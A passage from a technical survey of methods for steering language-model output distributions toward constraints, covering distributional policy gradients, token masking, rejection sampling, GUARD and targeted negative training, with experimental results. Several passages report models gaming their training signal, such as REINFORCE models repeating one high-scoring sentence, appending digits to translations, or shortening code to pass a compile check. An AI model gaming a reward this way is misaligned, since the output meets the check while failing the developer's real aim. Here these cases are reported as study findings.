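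The experiments compared GDC with three other methods. The first was REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for each text that met the constraint. The second was REINFORCE with the target's score P(y) as the reward. The third was the 2019 method of Ziegler and colleagues, an early form of KL-regularised fine-tuning.

Plain REINFORCE soon satisfied the constraints but moved very far from GPT-2. In the "Vampire" run, its texts contained little but that word. Ziegler's method satisfied the constraints slightly more often than GDC on average, but its training was less stable, and its outputs lacked variety in 5 of the 17 runs. GDC came closest to the target in KL(p‖π) and had the best diversity scores overall.

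The models differed greatly in variety in the "very positive" run, for which the paper counts repeated texts among 10,000 samples from each model. The model trained with REINFORCE on the target's score produced one sentence, a newspaper's thank-you to its supporters, all 10,000 times. The model trained with Ziegler's method produced the same sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times, together about 80% of its output. The GDC samples that the paper prints each occurred once.

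Always producing the single highest-scoring text maximizes the average score, so repetition is the correct solution to the second REINFORCE objective. The optimum of Ziegler's objective is a tilt that keeps all of the base model's outputs, so the collapse there was a failure of training, as in Dymetman's small experiment with sequences of three tokens.

GDC did not fully meet the constraints either. The average rate was still rising, but below 100%, when training stopped. To test whether the algorithm was the cause, Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing". These texts are exact samples from the target. The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 4,100 of them in the ordinary way and used the other 500 to detect overfitting. The model that best predicted those 500 texts included the word only 56% of the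 time, and higher rates came with overfitting. Distributional policy gradient is therefore not the only cause, though 4,100 texts is a small training set and more might improve the result.

### The biographies

Six runs constrained averages, and four of these also imposed a hard constraint on the subject's profession.

| Run | Feature | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
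| 2 | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 5 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| 6 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
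| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share that needed to change moved in the right direction, often by a large factor. In the second run, the share of business and politics was already close to its goal and stayed there, as it should under a minimal change. The rarest profession had the largest shortfalls.

The goals of the second run also force changes that the developer didn't ask for. They add up to 100%, but at least 57% of the base model's biographies match none of the four word lists. To meet all four goals, the target must offset each biography that matches no list with an extra match elsewhere, such as a person who is both an actor and a politician. It must therefore contain fewer people outside the lists, more people with two professions, or both.

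### Why the goals were missed

The I-projection meets every requirement exactly, so the shortfalls come from computing it and from training a model to imitate it. The search for λ stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single feature, that allows an error of up to ten percentage points, so the search could stop at a tilt with 40% of biographies about women. If it stopped near that limit, the model that wrote 36.7% of its biographies about women was close to the target it was trained on.

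In the imitation step, which minimizes the mass-covering divergence KL(p‖π), closing the last part of the gap reduces the loss only a little. If the target has exactly 50% women, the wrong share of women contributes 0.647 nats to KL(p‖π) for the base model and 0.037 nats for a model at 36.7%. Training has thus removed 94% of this contribution, and noise can easily hide the remaining 0.037 nats per biography. The same is true of hard constraints. For a model that writes about scientists 74.7% of the time, the remaining contribution is 0.29 nats, compared with 4.4 nats for the base model.

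The noise is large because the steps vary so much in size. In the scientist run, if women are again 7.4% of the base model's scientists, the ratio p(y)/a(y) is about 560 for a female scientist, 45 for a male scientist, and close to zero for everyone else. A batch of 2,048 texts from the base model contains about two female scientists, which dominate the change in π.

In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) subtracts a constant from the ratio p(y)/π(y), a remedy borrowed from reinforcement learning. The constant is 1, which is always the ratio's average over samples from π. Subtracting it leaves the average step unchanged but makes the estimates vary less. When π produces a text that the target excludes, the step now makes that text less likely instead of having no effect.

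*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) kept the target but changed the divergence used in training. It compared KL(p‖π), KL(π‖p), the total variation distance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the factor p(y)/π(y) becomes log(1 + p(y)/π(y)) − log 2, so a ratio of 560 gives a factor of about 5.6.

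Go and colleagues repeated the run with scientists, half of them women, and all three alternatives did better than the original mass-covering fit. Training on KL(π‖p) gave the best results, apparently with some loss of variety. In tests that required a particular word, the alternatives reached a lower KL(p‖π) than training on KL(p‖π) itself. The reason is probably noise rather than a limit on what the model can represent, because the original fit still lagged well behind when the target was a pretrained model with the same architecture, which π could match exactly. Larger batches reduced the noise but did not remove the difference. They recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a default because it balanced meeting the requirement and keeping variety well in all their experiments.

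Changing the divergence doesn't always make the model meet the constraint. In another test, the feature was a classifier's score for how favourably a text presents a religious group. GPT-2's average score for texts about Muslims was 0.677 times its average for texts about Christians. The constraint required the two averages to be equal, but training raised the ratio only to 0.801, closing less than two fifths of the gap.

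### Correcting the shares by sampling

The developer can also correct an imperfect model while generating text. Suppose the first run's model has the wrong share of women but is otherwise right. Keeping every biography of a woman and a random 58% of the others gives exactly half of each, and keeps about three texts in four. Applying the same method directly to the base model keeps about one text in seven. So for a single feature with a base rate of 7.4%, a developer who can use seven times the computation doesn't need to train anything.

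Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, generalise this correction. Exact rejection sampling requires an upper limit on P(y)/q(y) over all texts, which is unknown for a trained network. Their method instead chooses a cap c, keeps every text whose P(y)/q(y) exceeds c, and keeps any other text with probability P(y)/(c × q(y)). The total variation distance between the result and the target is at most the target's probability of texts whose ratio exceeds the cap. A higher cap gives a closer match but discards more texts, and the developer can estimate both effects in advance. They applied the method to the scientist biographies, among other tasks, and could come as close to the target as they wished by accepting fewer samples. A model trained with GDC is a useful q even when it misses its goals, because it produces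 far more usable texts than the base model.

### Models that answer prompts

The original GDC trains a model that writes without a prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extended it to prompts by giving each prompt its own target. This separate projection for each prompt keeps probability from moving between topics.

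The main change to the algorithm is that Korbak and colleagues estimate the acceptance rate Z for each prompt from a batch of answers and divide that prompt's training steps by it. With a single target, Z scales all the steps equally and can be ignored, but it differs between prompts. Without the correction, a prompt whose answers pass half the time would influence the model 100 times as strongly as one whose answers pass once in 200. Using the same Z for all prompts made results much worse for translation and summaries, but only slightly worse for code, where Z varied less.

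One task was to translate English sentences into French and write number words as digits. The base model, a small version of Google's T5, followed the digit rule in 0.6% of cases, and training raised this to about 70% with almost no loss of translation quality. A model trained with REINFORCE met the rule by adding all the digits at the end of each translation, which ruined the quality. In a second task, a small code model had to complete Python functions so that they compile. Training raised the share that compiled from about 40% to 65%, and the functions kept their usual length and complexity. With REINFORCE, the model wrote shorter functions, which leave less room for mistakes. These experiments all used hard constraints, and Korbak and colleagues left constraints on averages for future work.

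Smith and colleagues studied that case with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters. When the prompt asked for a children's story that begins with a lawyer, only 18% of the lawyers were women. The researchers required equal numbers of men and women in each of several professions. Asking for this in the prompt reduced the imbalance but left it large, so they trained one small add-on to the model to cover all the professions.

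They tested two methods. One estimates λ as GDC does and then minimises KL(π‖p). At the same distance from the base model, it was slightly but significantly better than GDC. The other avoids λ and minimises

(average of f under π − required average)² + w × KL(π‖a),

where w sets the balance between the two aims. It left less than a third of the imbalance that GDC left, but moved further from the base model. The movement was still small, at less than 0.01 nats per token, and the sample stories showed no loss of quality. The correction carried over only partly to six professions that were not in the training set: four became more balanced and two less.

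### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The second method doesn't need λ, so it can handle requirements for which the estimate of λ has no solution. Smith and colleagues used it on two models that generate protein structures, Genie2 and ESM3-open. Both produce too few proteins rich in beta strands, a common local shape of the protein chain. The requirement consisted of 99 averages taken from natural proteins, of which the method that estimates λ could use only 15. Training with the second method reduced the mismatch with nature nearly fivefold for Genie2 and about twofold for ESM3-open, though more of the structures were unusable. For Genie2, 14% were unusable after training, whereas adding random noise during generation, a simpler way to get variety, made 74% unusable.

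The result was less clean for an image model. Before training, 36% of its wildlife images showed lions and less than 7% showed foxes or wolves. The constraint required equal shares of six animals. Training reduced the total variation distance between the model's shares and equal shares from 0.306 to 0.101, but about 8% of the new images showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals into one.

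Rare features remain difficult with either method. In a simulation that aimed to halve the probability of a rare outcome, both methods removed 80% to 90% of the error when the outcome occurred once in 100 samples, but only about half of the error when it occurred once in 1,000. Each batch contained 100 samples, so most batches had no example of the rarer outcome. Larger batches would probably help.

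In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) apply a related projection to variety. They gave three families of open language models short prefixes from the models' own training data and found that the models' continuations varied less than the real ones. For OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the effective number of distinct continuations, by their measure, was 339 for the training data and 297 for the model. Their correction generates several continuations for each prefix and reweights them to reach a required level of variety, keeping each prefix's total weight fixed and the new weights close to the original ones. Because variety is not the average of a feature, the solution is not a simple tilt with a fixed feature. Their implementation also measures closeness with a distance other than KL divergence.

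## A rule on every output: token masking, rejection sampling and GUARD

The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained towards hard constraints never met them fully. More training would not have closed the gap completely, because a language model's last step, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so every text keeps some probability. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning alone cannot enforce a strict rule. Fine-tuning can make violations rare, but a model that breaks a rule once in a million outputs will still break it about ten times a day in a service that produces ten million outputs daily.

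Developers therefore have to enforce a strict rule when the model generates text. They can mask forbidden tokens at each step, discard finished outputs that break the rule, or first train an approximate model and then discard any of its outputs that break the rule. The target in each case is the I-projection p(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z, but not every method samples from it exactly.

### Masking forbidden tokens

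Masking sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero and rescales the others. For a grammar, a token is forbidden if no valid text begins with the text so far plus that token. Each step is an I-projection of the next-token distribution onto the permitted tokens, but the resulting distribution over whole texts is usually not the I-projection of the base model onto the valid texts.

For example, a base model might write two-token texts that begin with x or y, with probability 0.5 each. After x, the second token is bad with probability 0.9, and after y it is never bad. Permitted texts that begin with x have total probability 0.05 and those that begin with y have 0.5, so Z = 0.55. Under the I-projection, x begins 0.05/0.55, or 9%, of texts. Masking removes the bad token only at the second step, and it leaves x at 50% because x can still lead to a permitted text. The relative entropy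 of the masked distribution from the base model is 1.151 nats, while the minimum that satisfies the rule is 0.598.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct rule for each step. Let h(s) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial text s, ends with a permitted text. Then

p(v | s) = a(v | s) × h(s followed by v) / h(s).

For x at the first step, this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55, or 9%. Masking amounts to replacing h with 1 wherever it is above zero and then rescaling. Masking is exact only if, at every step, all the permitted tokens have the same chance of leading to a permitted text.

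Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ban on the word "malaria". Under the I-projection, the model is less likely to start a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, because that sentence would probably have ended in "malaria". With a mask, the model starts such sentences as often as before but has to end them with another word.

Masking also loses both guarantees of the I-projection. It divides the base model's probability for a permitted text by the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. As *AdapTrack* (2025) points out, these divisors differ from text to text, so the ratio between the probabilities of two permitted texts changes. In the example, the permitted texts that begin with x become ten times as likely, whereas the I-projection multiplies the probability of every permitted text by 1/Z = 1.82. This matters for safety because the probability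 of a bad text that the filter misses can also grow by much more than a factor of 1/Z if masking blocks the base model's usual continuations along the way.

Computing h would fix this, but it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Kim and colleagues mention two cases where this isn't a problem. If the rule only fixes how the text begins, the model can continue from that beginning. If the base model is an n-gram model, which predicts each token from only the last few, a standard algorithm combines it exactly with rules such as "contains this word". The algorithm doesn't apply to neural language models, because their predictions depend on all the preceding text.

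A mask may even fail to enforce the rule. JSON, a common format for structured data, uses nested brackets, and a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its token limit. The mask permits each bracket because a longer text could still close them all, but the output is invalid. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, know of no widely used masking system that prevents this. Their own mask prevents it for rules that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that reads the text once and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in. Their mask works backward from the token limit to find the states from which the text can still be completed in time, and blocks any token that leads to a different state.

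### The distortion in practice

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, measured the distortion for 14 small grammars of logical formulas, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model. KL(p‖masked) ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 nats and averaged about 0.16. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers compared the two distributions only on valid texts that appeared in 1,000 samples from the base model, and rescaled both to sum to one on those texts. The comparison therefore left out any probability that masking had moved to texts the base model rarely writes.

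The effect is larger when the rule concerns types, which specify what kind of value each part of a program may hold. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a mask that blocks type errors in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. Six open models wrote solutions to 159 short programming tasks. At a low sampling temperature, 82.3% of Qwen-2.5-32B's solutions passed all tests without the mask, and 72.3% passed with it. For Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, the share fell from 35.7% without the mask to 32.0% with it. The mask did not significantly improve this share for any model at any temperature.

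Biagiola and colleagues trace the loss to the checker behind the mask, which doesn't support some legal features of the language, such as calling a function before defining it. The checker rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the mask. One of them calls a function named isPalindrome before defining it. With the mask, the model writes "is", but the mask blocks the rest of the name, so the model writes isNaN instead, a built-in function that tests for something else. The resulting program has correct types but gives wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

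An I-projection with the same faulty checker would also exclude the original program, but it would move the probability to whole programs that were already likely, such as one that defines isPalindrome first. Masking does more damage because it blocks the model in the middle of a name. When Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar the checker covered completely, masking improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

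Text that a mask forces into the output also influences what the model writes next. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) had models answer school mathematics problems in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. Accuracy rose from 81% to 89% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Each field name defines a different hard constraint and so a different target distribution.

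### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the base model until one passes the filter. The accepted output is distributed exactly according to the I-projection p. The probability that the first k attempts fail and the next one produces the permitted output y is (1−Z)^k × a(y), and summing over all k ≥ 0 gives a(y)/Z = p(y).

The average number of attempts is 1/Z, but about one output in twenty takes more than three times that many. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough. With Z = 0.0023, a system limited to 1,000 attempts fails to produce an output that passes the filter about 10% of the time. It then needs a fallback that does pass, such as a standard refusal, and its outputs no longer follow p exactly. The user also can't watch the text appear word by word, because the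 system may still discard it.

When a rule can be checked on unfinished texts, most wasted attempts can be avoided. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method that records dead ends, meaning beginnings that no valid text shares. After each attempt, CARS adds every dead end that branches off from the text it has just generated. It draws the next attempt from the base model conditioned on avoiding all recorded dead ends, and still rejects the attempt if it is invalid. In the two-token example, after the first attempt that begins with x, CARS records the dead ends that make up 90% of what follows x. From then on, x begins 9% of attempts, and none of them fail.

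CARS is exact from the first accepted text onward because the dead ends it records remove only forbidden texts. Each stage therefore projects onto a smaller set that still contains every permitted text, and projecting in stages onto nested sets is exact.

Parys and colleagues compared these methods on 1,034 questions that a model had to translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as a reference query.

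| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Correct queries | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

All three methods use the same model and grammar, so the gap of about five points is due to sampling from the wrong distribution. In this case, avoiding that gap takes only 11% more attempts.

The saving was larger for XML files meant to expose bugs in a program that reads them. CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while plain rejection sampling failed to produce that many in 2,000. Its files also exercised about 7,985 lines of the program's code, compared with 7,115 for files written under a mask. CARS works poorly when violations appear late and share no common beginning. If a rule requires a certain token in position 20, each failed attempt rules out only one of a vast number of possible openings. On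 one set of SQL test files, no exact method produced 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models.

Other methods give up exactness for speed. An earlier method, ASAp, also learns from dead ends, but it generates every text under a mask, so its early samples are biased. Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples per grammar because of the computation it required. Its average divergence was about 0.35 nats, twice that of plain masking, and it took more than five times as long as masking. Their own method, SHIM, estimates h directly. It draws 1,000 texts from the base model in advance, checks which are valid, and fits a small statistical model that predicts validity from the parser's current state and the candidate token. Multiplying the masked probabilities by this estimate cut the average divergence to about 0.04 nats at roughly the speed of masking. On four SQL queries,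 SHIM did better than masking on three and worse on one.

Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts at once, weights each by how well it fits the target, and repeatedly copies those with high weights and drops the others. The result approaches p as the number of partial texts grows. To reduce the number needed, they approximate the language model with a simpler hidden Markov model, for which they can compute the chance that a partial text will end up permitted.

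### Why training can't reach the target in general

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, training alone cannot always make a model equal p, even if the model can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time cannot be solved in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Their theorem states that there is a polynomial-time base model a and a polynomial-time filter b for which no polynomial-time token-by-token model has the distribution p.

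The proof constructs such a pair. The base model generates a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, which assigns true or false to each of the puzzle's variables. The filter accepts the text if the solution is correct, which is easy to check. Under p, a puzzle can appear at the start of a text only if it has a solution. Suppose that a quick model π equals p. One could then test whether a puzzle has a solution by feeding it to π token by token and multiplying the probabilities π assigns to the tokens. The product would be above zero for a solvable puzzle and zero for an unsolvable one. This would be a quick test of solvability, and no such test exists if P ≠ NP.

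The same argument shows that an exact mask can be infeasible to compute. Deciding whether to permit the last token of a puzzle would require determining whether the completed puzzle has a solution.

The theorem excludes only an exact match. An ordinary softmax model already fails to match p because it never gives a probability of zero, and the theorem adds that no quick rule for inserting zeros can repair this in every case. It leaves open how close an approximation can come. An example in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that even approximation can fail badly. The texts in the example state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can produce them easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A token-by-token model has to write the number first and then factor it. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, the total variation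 distance between the model and the target is at least 0.99 for long enough numbers. (Texts that listed the factors before the product would be easy.)

Kim and colleagues' proof also assumes access to the model's next-token probabilities. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes that this is a stronger assumption than being able to draw the next token quickly, and works out which distributions remain possible under the weaker assumption. Standard language models compute these probabilities, so the theorem applies to them.

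### GUARD: train first, then reject

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, combines training with rejection sampling. The developer trains a model π to approximate p, then, because π will be imperfect, draws outputs from it until one passes the filter. Every returned output obeys the rule, as with any rejection sampler. If π's outputs pass the filter far more often than the base model's do, GUARD needs far fewer draws than rejection sampling from the base model.

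The price is that the accepted outputs follow π's preferences among permitted texts, which may differ from those of the base model. A short derivation links the two effects. Let Z′ be the acceptance rate of π. The accepted outputs have the distribution

r(y) = π(y) b(y) / Z′,

which is the I-projection of π onto the permitted set. The target p gives probability only to permitted outputs, and on those π(y) = Z′ × r(y). Therefore

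KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (Z′ r(y))] = KL(p‖r) − log Z′.

This is the Pythagorean identity again, with π in place of the base model. The first term on the right is the distortion of the final outputs, and the second measures how many attempts sampling needs. Neither term can be negative, so KL(p‖π) is an upper bound on both, and a mass-covering fit therefore limits both. A poor fit leads to extra attempts and some distortion, but the final outputs still satisfy the constraint.

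Kim and colleagues train π with the distributional policy gradient, the algorithm used for the biographies. Because it starts slowly on rare features, they first prompt the base model to satisfy the rule, keep the samples that pass, and fine-tune π on them. They then run the main training, using the unprompted base model as the reference for p.

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, wrote 30-token texts without a prompt, and each text had to contain the string "amazing". The base model's acceptance rate was 0.0023, or one text in 435. Training on 800,000 samples raised this to 0.416, so an accepted output took 2.4 attempts on average. Even counting the training samples, the trained model needs fewer samples in total than the base model after about 1,900 accepted outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered samples from the base model did worse with the same 800,000 samples,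 of which only about 1,800 would have passed the filter.

The accepted texts had a divergence KL(p‖r) of 0.633 nats from the target. Kim and colleagues also tried a crude sampler in which the base model writes 29 tokens and "amazing" is added as the last one if it hasn't appeared. This sampler also satisfies the rule every time, but its divergence from the target was 6.06 nats, almost the same as the unmodified base model's −log 0.0023, or 6.07 nats. The two are close because almost all the crude sampler's outputs are ordinary texts with "amazing" added at the end, and it produces texts that contain the word earlier exactly as rarely as the base model does.

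The second experiment used GPT-2, fine-tuned on short everyday stories. The model received an unhappy opening, such as an uncle who falls ill and can't afford health care, and had to write a happy ending. A story passed if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positive emotion. Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

A simpler way to raise the acceptance rate is to ask for the word or the happy ending in the prompt and reject the outputs that fail. Prompting needs no training, and it gave a high acceptance rate with Gemma-2B, but the accepted texts were much less varied. Kim and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is how much a text's short phrases (here, five tokens long) overlap with those in other texts from the same method, and with semantic similarity, which compares the texts' meanings using another language model. Lower values of both mean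 more variety.

| | Exact target | GUARD | Prompt, then reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing": Self-BLEU | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| "Amazing": semantic similarity | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Happy endings: Self-BLEU | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Happy endings: semantic similarity | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

GUARD's texts were nearly as varied as exact samples from the target. In the prompted texts, "amazing" tended to come near the start, whereas in the target it could appear anywhere, and the stories turned cheerful too soon. A prompt changes what kind of text the model writes, and rejection afterward can't undo that because it only removes texts that break the rule.

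A developer can get closer to p by drawing more samples. Kim and colleagues tested the method of Eikema and colleagues, which also rejects some permitted texts that π produces too often. Starting from a deliberately poor π, they halved the measured divergence with 1.36 times as many samples. A standard method, independent Metropolis–Hastings, needed ten times as many. They measured only where "amazing" appeared in the text, so the true divergence could be larger.

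Both experiments used small models and short texts, and the stories started from only five openings. GUARD also does not keep the 1/Z limit on how much more likely any single output can become, so a rare bad text could become much more common even with an average divergence of 0.633 nats.

### What the filter misses

The main objection to any such guarantee is that it covers only the filter b, not the harm b is meant to prevent. Kim and colleagues concede this and treat designing the filter as a separate problem. For example, one of their prompted stories about the sick uncle expresses hope that a grandmother will get better soon and ends "Best of luck! Ever!" The classifier scored that last sentence above 0.98, so the story counts as having a happy ending, though nobody in it has recovered.

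How much this matters depends on the rule. A program can check exactly whether a finished text contains a given string, stays within a length limit, fits a grammar or a JSON schema, or compiles. A proof checker can verify a formal proof. Masking and CARS need a check that also works on unfinished texts, which is possible for strings, lengths and grammars. The check has to be applied to the text rather than to single tokens, because Gemma can write "amazing" as one token or as "ama" followed by "zing". Types are harder to check on unfinished programs. According to Biagiola and colleagues, a checker for a complex type system has to either let some invalid programs through or block some valid ones.

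Most rules that matter for safety cannot be checked exactly by a program. A filter for harmful, misleading or insulting answers has to be a classifier, a list of banned words or another model. Correctness often cannot be checked exactly either. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, can miss unusual cases, and that automatic checkers for mathematics often recognise only some of the correct answers.

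A formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows how a filter's errors carry over to the output. Let c be the share of the base model's outputs that are truly acceptable, t the probability that the filter passes an acceptable output, and f the probability that it passes an unacceptable one. Then

Z = t c + f (1−c),

and the share of accepted outputs that are in fact unacceptable is f (1−c) / Z.

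Suppose a filter accepts 95% of acceptable outputs (t = 0.95) and 1% of bad ones (f = 0.01). If 90% of the base model's outputs are acceptable, only 0.12% of those the filter accepts are bad. That share rises to 51% with the same filter if only 1% of the base model's outputs are acceptable. The guarantee is therefore weakest when acceptable outputs are rare, which is when GUARD's training is worthwhile. Training towards p doesn't correct these errors, because p includes every bad output that the filter accepts.

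Allowing more attempts can make results worse when the same system handles many tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a system that keeps writing programs until one passes the unit tests, with error rates taken from Llama 3.1 8B. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even if computation was free. The system solves easy tasks within the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are mostly ones it can hardly ever solve, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be a wrong one that the tests failed to catch than a correct one. Raising the filter's threshold lowers f, but it usually lowers t as well, so the system needs more attempts and rejects more good answers.

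## Training against unwanted outputs: negative examples and rare failures

Rejection sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the system must check every output and discard the bad ones for as long as it runs. A developer who has examples of bad outputs, or a program that scores outputs, may prefer to train the model to avoid the bad ones. Training does not guarantee that they will never appear, but it does not slow the model's answers. The difficulty is removing the bad outputs without disturbing the rest of the distribution.

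### Where the freed probability goes

The simplest methods directly lower the probability of bad text. Let u be the probability the model gives an unwanted token. Negative-likelihood training minimises log u. Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), minimises −log(1−u). One use is to reduce repetition, where the unwanted tokens are those already in the text, except the correct next token, as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) explains.

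Both losses depend only on u. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) point out in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* that a model that moves all the freed probability to one acceptable token therefore gets the same loss as one that spreads it over all of them. Where the probability goes depends on the training steps. The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a step against one token raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities. The ratios between the other tokens' probabilities would stay the same only if all their logits rose by the same amount, so the most likely of these tokens gains the most.

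In the four-answer example, suppose training adjusts the four logits directly, in small steps, until the harmful answer's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Both losses move the logits along the same path because their gradients differ only in size.

| | Base model | Closest distribution with harmful answer at 0.01 | Result of either loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.709 |
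| Second answer | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.187 |
| Third answer | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.094 |
| Fourth answer (harmful) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.071 | 0.126 |

The second and third answers lose probability even though nothing is wrong with them. If training continues until the harmful answer's probability is 0.001, the first answer's probability reaches 0.87, and in the limit it approaches 1.

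*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalised output is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same effect in training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, where the gap between the two can widen while both become less likely. A real network shares its parameters across all texts, so the side effects won't match the example exactly.

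The usual remedy is to add an ordinary likelihood term for the acceptable tokens in the same text. Zhang and colleagues found that without this term, the model wrote only disfluent text after a few training steps. But the term gives no target at the position of the bad token. The original unlikelihood method takes a correct token for that position from the training text, which a developer who has only bad examples can't do.

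### Targeted Negative Training

Zhang and colleagues' method, Targeted Negative Training (TNT), sets a target for every position. The developer has the base model respond to a set of prompts and marks the unwanted parts of its outputs. At each position t, the target pₜ is the base model's next-token distribution with the marked token set to zero and the rest rescaled. This is the I-projection of that one distribution. Where nothing is marked, the target is the base model's distribution itself. Training minimises the average, over prompts and the base model's outputs, of

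Σ D(pₜ, πₜ),

where the sum runs over positions, πₜ is the trained model's next-token distribution, and D is either KL(pₜ‖πₜ) or KL(πₜ‖pₜ). An extra weight on the marked positions controls how strongly training suppresses the unwanted tokens.

One pass through a network gives the probability of every possible next token, so training can compute D exactly instead of estimating it from samples. KL(πₜ‖pₜ) would be infinite at marked tokens, so for that version Zhang and colleagues add 0.000001 to every target probability and rescale. The target always comes from the original model, which must therefore stay in memory during training. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that when its target changed along with the model during training, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token.

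The main experiments used a version of Google's T5 with 220 million parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model summarised news articles, and a summary counted as containing a hallucination if it named something that an automatic check did not find in the article. In the second, the model replied to online comments, and a classifier marked toxic words. Zhang and colleagues used BLEU to measure how much the model's new outputs overlapped with its original ones, where 100 means no change. The table compares versions that removed at least 75% of the unwanted behaviour. It also shows how often two obvious faults occurred, repeated words and stray question marks mid-sentence.

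| | Unwanted outputs | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replies:** base model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNT, KL(pₜ‖πₜ) everywhere | 1.9% | 61.1 | 33 | 3 |
| TNT, KL(πₜ‖pₜ) at marked tokens only | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |
| **Summaries:** base model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
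| Negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| TNT, ordinary likelihood at unmarked tokens | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |

In one case, the base model wrote that an airline had cancelled flights between the UK and the Republic of Ireland, and the check flagged both country names. After negative-likelihood training, the summary ended in a long string of "the". After one form of TNT, the summary referred to flights "between the two countries".

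TNT was clearly better for replies. For summaries at this level of reduction, it changed the model about as much as unlikelihood training but produced fewer faults. The version of TNT that changed the model least could not reduce unwanted behaviour beyond a certain point. With a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2, TNT gave the better trade-off until it had removed half of the hallucinations, after which removing more was difficult. The older losses removed more but added many more obvious faults.

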